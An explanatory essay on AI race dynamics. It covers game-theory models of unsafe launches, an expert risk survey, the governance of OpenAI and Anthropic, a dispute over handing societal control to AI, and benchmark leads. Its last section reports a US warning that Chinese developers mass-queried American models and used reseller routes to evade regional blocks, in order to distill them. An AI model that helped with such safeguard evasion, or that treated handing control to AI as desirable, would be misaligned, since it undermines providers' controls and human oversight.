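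The researchers registered two predictions in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and people's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices in the race. Both predictions were wrong. Players in the 60 and 90 percent groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64 percent, a statistically significant but not large difference.

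The payoffs help explain why a maximum setback risk of 90 percent deterred so few people. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each ends with 59 units. If one player instead chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright. Even with the 90 percent maximum, the chance of a setback is then only 10 percent, so the player can expect about 99 units. The rival then has a reason to choose Unsafe twice. This is the undercutting from the racing model, and it can raise a player's expected payoff even when a player who always chose Unsafe would probably lose everything.

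After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players copied each other. In a regression that controlled for a player's own last move and position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. People who chose Unsafe in the first round tended to choose it more often later.

The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is much less certain. In one version of the full analysis, after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. After players had chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimate is reversed, and those who were ahead were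 slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. In the type of regression the researchers had planned in advance, neither the rival's last move nor race position is significant on its own. The experiment provides better evidence that people match a rival's risks than that falling behind makes them reckless.

The game also can't show that competition makes people take more risks, because nobody played without competing. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the game doesn't test Tan's claim about a disaster that hurts everyone.

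Someone risking a few pounds in a 20-minute game may behave very differently from a company with a board, regulators and a reputation. The researchers accept that their race was short and simplified, and that real developers face these other pressures. But they note that people also tend to copy their opponent's last move in experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard game about cooperation. This makes the copying less likely to be a quirk of their design, but it doesn't show that companies behave the same way.

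### What 272 experts expected

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, read one another's answers and may revise their own. The experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise.

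One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that developers or states race for an advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks, the two other highest-rated risks. On average, they put the chance of catastrophic harm from competition by 2030 at 16.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6) if companies and governments carried on as before. They rated the concentration of power almost as severe, at 3.47, with an 18 percent chance of catastrophe. So they did not clearly rate either a close race or a single winner as the greater danger.

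The study defines catastrophe broadly, to include more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or damage on a similar scale to something like democracy. OpenAI's infrastructure commitments are about 14 times that financial threshold. The 16.6 percent is therefore not an estimate of the chance that humanity loses control of AI. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

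The study isn't fully independent of the other research either. Many of its co-authors took part as experts, and one co-author, Han, helped run the race experiment. The study is good evidence that specialists take the danger seriously, but weaker evidence of how large the danger is.

The experts thought the chance of catastrophe from competition would fall to 7 percent if companies and governments took "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures. That was one of the largest falls for any risk, while the figure for concentrated power fell only to 11 percent. The experts may have thought rivalry was easier to manage. But risks with high starting figures could fall further, and the study didn't specify the measures, so the experts may have imagined different ones.

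### Whether competition can reward safety

Armstrong and colleagues suggested adding uncertain information, different levels of enmity and a race that unfolds over time to their model, but they thought the simple version was enough to give useful insights. Critics think that some of what the model leaves out would change the result.

One objection is that second place may be worth a lot. OpenAI and Anthropic both have large businesses, and customers often buy from more than one developer. The racing model represents a valuable second place as a low e, and Tan's model represents it as a share S of AGI's value that goes to the follower. In the example with D at 20, giving the follower 20 percent would raise the launch threshold from 1.25 to about 2.1. Launching still wouldn't be worth the risk until V reached about 7.8, so most of the suicide region would remain. It would close only when the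 follower's share reached about 44 percent.

Tan therefore suggests a "windfall clause", an agreement that the winner will share its gains. But the follower would have to trust the winner to pay, and a winner strong enough to dominate everyone could stop paying. Tan assumes the first AGI would bring that kind of dominance. If it wouldn't, developers have much less reason to launch early.

A second objection is that safety can help a developer win. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion, a commenter suggested to Armstrong that teams would need to be safe in at least some respects for their AI to work in the real world. A bank, for example, would have little use for a model that invents account balances. In the racing model, safety would then slow a team down less. If complete safety took half a point off a team's score instead of a whole point, the chance of disaster in the first example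 would fall from 80 to 60 percent. If it took off a fifth of a point or less, the leader could be completely safe and still win.

But the safety that customers pay for may not prevent catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes accidents that harm a product's buyers from accidents that harm other people. Buyers can punish a company for the first kind by going elsewhere. Market pressure is much weaker when the victims are strangers, and weakest for rare catastrophes, which people tend to underestimate. The bank might keep using a cheap and accurate model even if that model could help somebody build a weapon.

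Trout sees other reasons why developers would do too little about safety. Safety research costs a lot at the start, and rivals can use the results. An AI accident comparable to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would damage the whole industry's reputation, so the developer responsible would bear only part of the harm. Overconfident founders and a race for market share make the neglect of safety worse.

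Liability could make the developer that causes a disaster pay for it. In Tan's model, a cost that only the launching player bears doesn't cancel out. He proposes that developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they launch without an independent safety certificate, because after the worst disasters there might be nobody left to pay or sue. In the example, a deposit of 10 would raise the launch threshold from 1.25 to 3.75. The deposit would have to be 2D, twice the damage a disaster does to each player, to make a developer as careful as the two players together would want. Tan concedes that nobody could post such a sum for a global catastrophe, and he expects liability to work best for serious disasters that people survive. A developer might also decide that dominating the world was worth losing its deposit.

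Ordinary lawsuits have a similar limit, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A company worth $100 billion would lose the same amount whether it caused $100 billion of damage or $10 trillion. Trout wants governments to require insurance against catastrophic risks, preferably from one specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. With its own money at stake, the insurer would have a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research.

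Competing repeatedly might also encourage caution. Developers release new models every few months, so a company that cuts corners can expect its rivals to do the same next time. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of players who followed one of four simple strategies and tended to imitate whoever earned more. Always choosing Unsafe did best when the maximum risk of a setback was 10 percent. When the maximum was 90 percent, the best strategy was to start with Safe and then copy the other player, so two players using it would never choose Unsafe.

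Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a hopeful result with another model in 2025. In their model, two players can keep cooperating if the harm from a misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of being first, so a larger possible disaster does restrain them. Tan replies that they describe the choice before a race begins, when each player can still decide whether to cooperate, while he describes a race already under way, in which each player expects the other to keep accelerating.

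The threat of retaliation also deters developers only while the contest continues, so a developer about to launch a system that would end it has no reason to fear its rivals' response. Caution could survive if AGI arrives gradually, through many releases that each matter a little, because developers would have to keep dealing with one another. If one launch decides everything, developers might rush at the end even after a long record of cooperation.

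## How far fear of each other's control shaped the American developers

In autumn 2026 Altman remarked that many founders trust only themselves to build this technology. If he is right, fear of one another explains much of how the American industry formed. Musk and Altman would have set up OpenAI because they did not trust Google, and Amodei would have set up Anthropic because he did not trust OpenAI. But Altman co-founded OpenAI and lost staff to Anthropic, so the private emails and notes disclosed in court are better evidence than his remark. An email that mentions a fear still doesn't prove that the fear caused a decision, since money, the need for compute, scientific disagreement or personal distrust could have led to the same one.

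### DeepMind's owner and OpenAI's founding

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for several hundred million dollars. Money and compute explain the sale well, since the London laboratory, which Hassabis had co-founded in 2010, had little to sell, and Google had cash and data centres. But press reports at the time said that the founders also insisted on an ethics board to oversee how Google used their work. They probably did not fully trust their new owner, although the board was also easy for Google to promise.

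DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for more independence. In May 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended the talks, in which DeepMind had sought a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. Its leaders had reportedly argued that a single company should not control such powerful AI. That argument reflects fear of control, but the evidence for it is a later newspaper account, and managers of acquired companies often want independence for more ordinary reasons. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group.

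The evidence is much better for OpenAI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed a laboratory that would build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, because a future with widely distributed AI seemed the safest. These emails, which came out in Musk's later lawsuit, show fear of Google was part of the plan months before OpenAI existed. They are partly a sales pitch, since Altman wanted support from Musk, who was rich and already worried about Google.

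Musk's email of February 2016 is harder to discount, because it shows him agreeing to spend more out of fear that DeepMind would win. He told his colleagues at OpenAI to offer researchers more money, or DeepMind would beat them. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The email is unreliable evidence of what Hassabis believed.

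Sutskever and Musk wanted to stop Google from controlling AGI, but they did not plan to give up control of any AGI that OpenAI built. Although OpenAI's name suggested that it would prevent concentrated power by publishing its research so that nobody could own it, Sutskever wrote to Musk in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment, and Musk agreed.

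### The quarrel of 2017

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for compute, far more than a nonprofit could expect from donors. They discussed creating a for-profit company to raise the money, but the talks broke down over who would run it.

Musk wanted a majority of the shares and to be chief executive. In a September email he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly. Sutskever replied a week later for himself and Brockman, warning that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them that he didn't want such control, but the negotiations had convinced them that it was extremely important to him. Sutskever also reminded Musk of Musk's own fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". He and Brockman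 shared that fear, he wrote, so it would be a bad idea to create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to.

In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman questioned Altman's motives. They didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and they complained that his reasons kept changing. They also asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. In 2026 Altman said he was proud of having refused Musk "unilateral control", which fits their complaint about Musk, but his account leaves out that these two co-founders were worried about him too.

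Musk answered that he had had enough. He would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay with the nonprofit.

No other episode has such strong evidence that fear of control affected a decision. Sutskever and Brockman wrote down their objection years before the lawsuit, sent it to the two men it concerned, and risked losing their most important donor. But money mattered as well. A majority stake could have made Musk much richer, and OpenAI, while opposing him in court, said he had told the others he needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars. In private notes from 2017, which also came out in the case, Brockman asked what would take him to $1 billion and wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk. Brockman could have both wanted to be rich and sincerely feared a dictatorship, so neither the written objection nor the notes rule out the other motive.

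Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI told the public that he was leaving to avoid a conflict of interest, because Tesla was doing more work on AI. In emails from the preceding weeks, he had argued that OpenAI was falling far behind Google and endorsed a suggestion that it attach itself to Tesla, which could pay for the compute. The others refused. The need for compute explains his departure at least as well as fear does, but the two are hard to separate. Musk wanted the compute to create a counterweight to Google, and under his plan a company he ran would have owned that counterweight.

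### The founding of Anthropic

Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic left OpenAI in late 2020, usually explained as a dispute over safety. DT Next's *For OpenAI’s Altman, Anthropic’s Amodei competition getting deeply personal* says Amodei thought Altman was moving too quickly to commercialise the technology. Mint's *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI* also reports that the founders were concerned about safety, but adds that they and their former colleagues fought over power and credit.

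The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* summarises some of those fights. Amodei, who helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, reportedly wanted Brockman to have as little say in it as possible. Amodei also repeatedly felt sidelined, for example when his colleagues left him out of a meeting with Barack Obama.

One dispute was directly about who should have AGI. OpenAI's leaders debated whether they might one day sell it to governments, or to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. This resembles the reported "countries plan", which OpenAI denies. Amodei found the idea of such a sale completely unacceptable, but Brockman did not. The argument was early in Amodei's time at OpenAI, so it doesn't explain why he left when he did.

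Scientific disagreement explains little about why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, because they kept training ever larger language models at Anthropic, as they had done before. Money also seems a weak explanation, since they left an established laboratory backed by Microsoft for a new company with no product. Amodei said in a 2024 podcast interview that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and that it is better to take people you trust and pursue your own. This sounds rather like Altman's remark about founders, except that Amodei presents it as a virtue.

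Fear of each other's control may well have contributed, but the evidence is much weaker than it is for 2017. Mint relied on interviews with current and former employees of the two companies, and with people close to their leaders. They were recalling events from years earlier, and many of them presumably had shares in one company or the other.

The later rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic often looks like ordinary competition. According to HotNews.ro's *„Război total”. În culisele luptei pentru putere*, which relays a Reuters report, Altman learned in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and immediately told his staff to speed up work on theirs. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. Four people confirmed the story to Reuters. It shows that Altman did not want to be second, but he might have felt that way about any product. The two companies later competed to go public first.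 Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially, and OpenAI followed a week later. Both thought that the first company to list would influence how investors valued the other, and that its chief executive would become the industry's main voice.

Personal distrust is easier to document for 2026 than for 2020. After OpenAI took a Pentagon deal during Anthropic's dispute with the department, Amodei called OpenAI "mendacious" in a Slack post and described "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman". He also compared the lawsuit between Altman and Musk to the fight between Hitler and Stalin, according to Mint. But people within Anthropic say its brand strategy is to present the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, so a bad opinion of OpenAI is useful to the business, even if Amodei sincerely holds it.

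### The dismissal and return of Altman

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman. They were Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. In a statement that day, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had made its job harder. Sutskever had begun an earlier memo to the other three by accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another.

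Both documents date from the time and concern honesty. Neither accuses Altman of trying to become an AGI dictator, as Sutskever's 2017 email had warned Musk might. But the dispute did involve control in a more ordinary sense, because the board existed partly to overrule the chief executive when necessary, and it couldn't do that well if it didn't believe what he told it. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She gave these accounts later and had to defend her decision.

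Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft if the board did not resign. Sutskever also signed it and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The employees may have been loyal to Altman or thought the board had explained itself badly. Many also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

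A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board found that a breakdown in trust caused it, not concerns about safety, finances or the pace of development. The Decoder writes that the investigation cleared Altman of being manipulative and dishonest. In its published summary, OpenAI made the narrower claim that his conduct did not require the board to remove him. Personal distrust is therefore the best-supported explanation for the dismissal, although the new board, with Altman back in charge of the company, had reasons to prefer that explanation to one about safety.

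### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in California state court in February 2024. He withdrew that case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. He alleged that they had persuaded him to give money to a charity that would develop AGI for everyone, then turned it into a business that enriched them and Microsoft. OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted control for himself, failed to get it, and was now trying to hold back a competitor of xAI, his own AI company. Lawyers wrote both accounts to win a case, so neither is much evidence of anyone's motive.

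Sutskever testified in the case in October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the board dismissed him. Much of his memo came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and he had not checked all of it with the people it described. He also testified that, soon after the dismissal, the board had discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the merger, and it did not go ahead.

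That testimony suggests that not everyone fears a single dominant developer. Some directors were willing to consider merging two of the leading laboratories the same week they removed a chief executive they distrusted. They may have thought it safer to concentrate power in people they trusted than to divide it between people they didn't. If so, they had the attitude that Altman attributed to founders.

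The emails and Brockman's notes are unsworn, but they may be more useful than the testimony for judging motive, because the people who wrote them were not preparing for a trial. However, lawyers later chose which ones to publicise.

Musk's actions outside the case suggest that he wanted more than to restore the charity. In February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and the board refused. He might have made the offer because he feared Altman's control, because he wanted control himself, or because a high bid would make OpenAI's restructuring more expensive.

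By the 2026 trial, Musk's goals included removing Altman, who was still running OpenAI in November. The legal questions were whether OpenAI had broken enforceable promises and whether Musk had sued in time, and a court can answer both without deciding whose fears were sincere.

### Who can outvote whom

If founders fear one another's control, they should want voting arrangements that protect their own. Most of the American developers have such arrangements.

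| Developer | Who has the deciding vote | Main limit on that vote |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove the company's directors | Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board |
| Anthropic | Seven founders on general shareholder matters; a trust for most of the board | The founders and the trust each elect only some of the directors |
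| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together have just over half the votes in its parent, Alphabet | Neither has a majority alone |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61 percent of the votes | No other shareholder can outvote him |
| SpaceXAI | Elon Musk, through its owner, SpaceX | Other shareholders have little power over him |

OpenAI's arrangement dates from its restructuring in October 2025, and the figures for Google and Meta are from the same year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that SpaceX's stock market listing in 2026 concentrated power with Musk. Altman has no special block of votes, so OpenAI's directors could in principle dismiss him again, though the events of 2023 suggest that they would also need the staff's support. Hassabis has no comparable power over Google, roughly the position DeepMind's leaders had tried to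 escape.

Anthropic's rules are the most complicated. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed three days before the flotation closed, confirms that a company belonging to the seven founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, however many other shares exist, but no right to any profit. The ordinary Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry the other 49.9 percent. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of them can decide it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Those four can outvote the other three founders and every public shareholder combined.

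However, *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) says that general shareholder votes elect only three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, although one of those seats needs additional approval. The trust's members choose their own successors and are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. The founders could therefore be outvoted on the board even if they won every ordinary shareholder vote. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes that the founders can overrule the trust with the support of employees, who have a special class of shares for certain votes. He expects the founders to run the company until enough of them leave, and the trust to take over after that.

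Anthropic's suppliers Amazon and Google together own 28 percent of its stock, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. Their contracts with Anthropic for computing power and financing may matter more in practice than a vote would.

The founders clearly wanted to keep control, and the Class F share shows that they wanted it separately from any additional income. The prospectus warns investors that the company may make decisions that conflict with its financial interests. This warning is better evidence than an essay because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. But control also protects the founders' existing wealth. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* counts 245 million shares for Amodei, including some stock options. These were worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. The Straits Times reports that the founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity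 to charity, which makes money a less likely motive but doesn't rule it out.

Other founders have kept control of companies that had nothing to do with AGI, so keeping control does not by itself show fear of an AGI dictatorship. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares Anthropic's arrangement to those at Meta and SpaceX and to the family control of *The New York Times*. Unlike Meta and SpaceX, Anthropic gives its chief executive only one of seven votes and lets a separate trust elect most of the board. One would expect such limits from people who worry about control by any one person, including a colleague, but also from founders who want investors and regulators to trust them.

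### The "handover" dispute

Five days after the flotation closed, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that AI leaders were also quarrelling over whether to hand control to AI itself. According to her unnamed sources, a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. They said that once AI could prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control might be irrational or even unethical.

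Alexandr Wang, now Meta's top AI leader, had written on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman had said earlier in the month, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Mills treated both remarks as criticism of Anthropic's worldview, but noted that the company's critics had not yet named it. Dean Ball, who did policy work for the Trump administration before moving to OpenAI, told her that the view was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but that not all of them welcome it.

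The article also cited a slide on Anthropic's product vision, from several years earlier, that came out in litigation. It described its "vision for a better world" as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide is a document from the time, unlike the unnamed sources' description of opinion inside the company, but it doesn't show how many people agreed with the phrase or whether its author meant it seriously.

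An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had supported human control in many public remarks, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei responded himself the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should be subject to legitimate democratic processes. He distinguished between letting AI govern people and letting it do tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

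Amodei's earlier statements mostly fit this distinction, but some are harder to place. He told *The New York Times* in February that people would really want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, which could describe a medical task. But in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he described an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, and deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. He presented this as one possibility and said that the AI's judgments could derive from human values, so it is not evidence that he wants AI to rule. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

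Amodei accused the rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", according to *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), an Axios follow-up republished by Ya Libnan. He said they repeated slogans about human control without building their products any differently. The timing gives his accusation some support. Anthropic had just gone public, its shares had fallen below their offer price that day, and OpenAI was preparing to go public too. Mills also reported that some AI leaders feared that talk of handing over decisions would feed a public backlash against the industry. They would have reason to distance themselves from such talk even if they did not fear Anthropic.

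Altman had taken this position before the dispute. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), published in September, he said that "people should run the future, not AI" and that OpenAI did not want to be the only company. He was still speaking publicly, though, and had a company to promote. Sutskever's email is better evidence of motive than any of the public remarks, because sending it was likely to hurt him.

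Amodei has also spoken publicly about his fear of concentrated control. When CBS asked him in September whether he would give the technology to the government, he said he worried that one government acting alone could misuse it "just as easily as a single company could". He suggested some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments, which he expected to take years. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that nobody voted on whether to build AGI. On this view, Amodei and his rivals are arguing over who should supervise a decision they have already made for everybody else.

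People who warn about a handover and people who warn about a dictator may also fear some of the same outcomes. A developer that let its model run part of the economy would not necessarily have given up control, because it trained the model and might still be able to change it. Who had the deciding vote at Anthropic or Meta would matter a great deal if four of Anthropic's founders, or Zuckerberg alone, could decide what such a model valued, and much less if nobody could change the model any longer.

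## How long a lead lasts

A founder's deciding vote gives them control of AGI only if their company stays ahead of its rivals. Since early 2024, no developer has led for much more than seven months, at least among models that outsiders can test.

### Who has led, and for how long

The best single record of who was ahead is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI, a research organisation, computes from more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). One benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, by fitting an S-shaped curve to each benchmark:

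expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. If D were 150 and a were 0.2, a model at 140 would score about 12 percent, one at 150 would score 50 percent, and one at 160 about 88 percent.

Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but a gap of ten points should mean the same anywhere on it. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Epoch refits all the scores as new results come in, so a model's score can shift slightly.

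OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. Those 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead among them was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1.

The seven-week figure understates how long companies led, because Epoch AI counts models, and OpenAI's new models often overtook its own older ones. Between 29 February 2024 and 9 June 2026, first place passed from one company to another only nine times, according to a later Epoch AI table. OpenAI held it for 668 of those 831 days, including three stretches of about six to seven months, while Anthropic held it for 124 days and Google for 39.

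Some of the changes in the lead were also too small to be certain. Claude Fable 5 took the lead by 0.8 points in June 2026 in the later table, but it was 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro in the earlier one. The margin of error on each score spans about six points.

OpenAI was usually ahead, but only by a few months. Other companies took 216 days to pass its o3 model, 103 days to pass GPT-5, 126 days to pass GPT-5.2 Pro and 47 days to pass GPT-5.5 Pro.

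A lead also loses its value quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first of 147 models at its release in November 2025 and 55th of 240 by mid-November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*. By then the best score on Epoch's index had reached 173, over ten points above Fable 5's score in June. That is a rise of about 24 points a year, compared with the 14 a year that Epoch had measured since September 2024, though a new edition of the index could explain part of the difference.

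That progress seems to have come from more than one company, so it doesn't show that any one of them is pulling away. Globaia, which uses Epoch's data, counts 12 changes in the leading company by the time the record reached 174, which suggests that about three came after June. On a different index, from Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were tied for first in September.

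### How far behind the followers are

Converting a gap in points into a gap in months requires choosing which American model to count from. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored 139.7. That was higher than o1-mini, a leading model that OpenAI had released 130 days earlier, but lower than o1, the first American model to score above R1, which had come out 34 days earlier. R1's lag was therefore about four months counting from o1-mini, or one month counting from o1. Epoch seems to use the longer count, since the shortest Chinese lag it reports is four months.

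The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the time between an open-weight model and the first closed model that scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds results for particular skills.

| Comparison | Lag | Measured on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch's index | Epoch AI |
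| Best open-weight models behind the frontier, earlier estimate | 3 months, or about 7 points | Epoch's index | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models behind closed ones, since January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points | Epoch's index | Epoch AI |
| Zhipu's GLM-5.2 behind closed models, June 2026 | 3.4 months | Artificial Analysis index | yaroslavvb |
| Best open-weight model in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch's cybersecurity index | Epoch AI |
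| Open-weight models reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months | One benchmark of 60 photos | Epoch AI |

The measured lag can depend as much on the choice of index as on how the lag is counted. On Epoch's index, the first closed model to score above GLM-5.2 was Gemini 3 Pro, which was seven months older. That is twice the lag that yaroslavvb found for GLM-5.2 using the same counting method on a different index.

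The Chinese and open-weight figures overlap because most of the best open-weight models now come from China. The Chinese average goes back to 2023, when followers were slower, which probably explains part of the difference between seven months and four. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. But R1 arrived four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Tang Jie's forecast that China would match Fable before 2027 implies a lag of under seven months.

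Public benchmarks probably make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for public benchmarks. But the private results may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which can make the models perform worse.

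Even a lag of a few months can be a large difference in ability. If five points still correspond to a doubling of task length, the eight-point gap means the best closed models can handle tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight models.

### How followers catch up

A leader shows its competitors that an approach works just by releasing a product, as OpenAI did with its reasoning models in September 2024. DeepSeek then published R1's weights, which gave anyone a working example to study and build on.

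Followers can also train comparable models with less compute than leaders used. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored within a point of GPT-5, which was then eight months old, with about a seventh of the estimated training compute. It beat Grok 4, which xAI had released nine months earlier, with about a fiftieth. Epoch calls its estimates for the two American models speculative, but only a very large error would reverse the comparison with Grok 4. The estimates also leave out any compute that other companies paid for and that a follower benefited from through distillation, which means training on another model's outputs.

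People take knowledge with them when they change jobs, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Moves from the United States to China seem to matter less. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI, writes that of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much and have less compute for experiments. Some well-known researchers have nevertheless returned to China, including Moonshot's Yang Zhilin and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu.

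Distillation lets a follower learn from a stronger model without hiring the people who built it. The follower sends the model many questions, collects the answers and any reasoning it can extract, discards the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest. It never sees the stronger model's parameters and learns only what its questions elicit, but it avoids much of the cost of discovering how to produce good answers.

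The technique has probably become more useful as developers have shifted compute toward post-training, the stage in which they refine a model after it has learned from a mass of text. Answers from a stronger model are useful material for that stage. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55 percent by late 2026.

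### The American warning about distillation

On 8 September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu) of industrial-scale distillation. Their warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), says the companies have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It calls distillation the core of the companies' strategy and says that it greatly shortens their development time.

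According to the agencies, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They also used a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", to get around American companies' regional restrictions. Their software switched to another route when an American company blocked one.

The agencies' most striking accusation is that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot launched K3 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, and access to Fable 5 was closed for nearly three weeks in June, so the data could probably have affected only the last stages of K3's training. If the agencies are right, though, a follower can copy part of a new model's ability within weeks.

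The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. R1 also came out before most of the models that the agencies list as its sources, although later versions of R1 and V3 could have used some of them. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download. These problems are a reason not to rely on the lists for the history of any one model, but they don't refute the main accusation.

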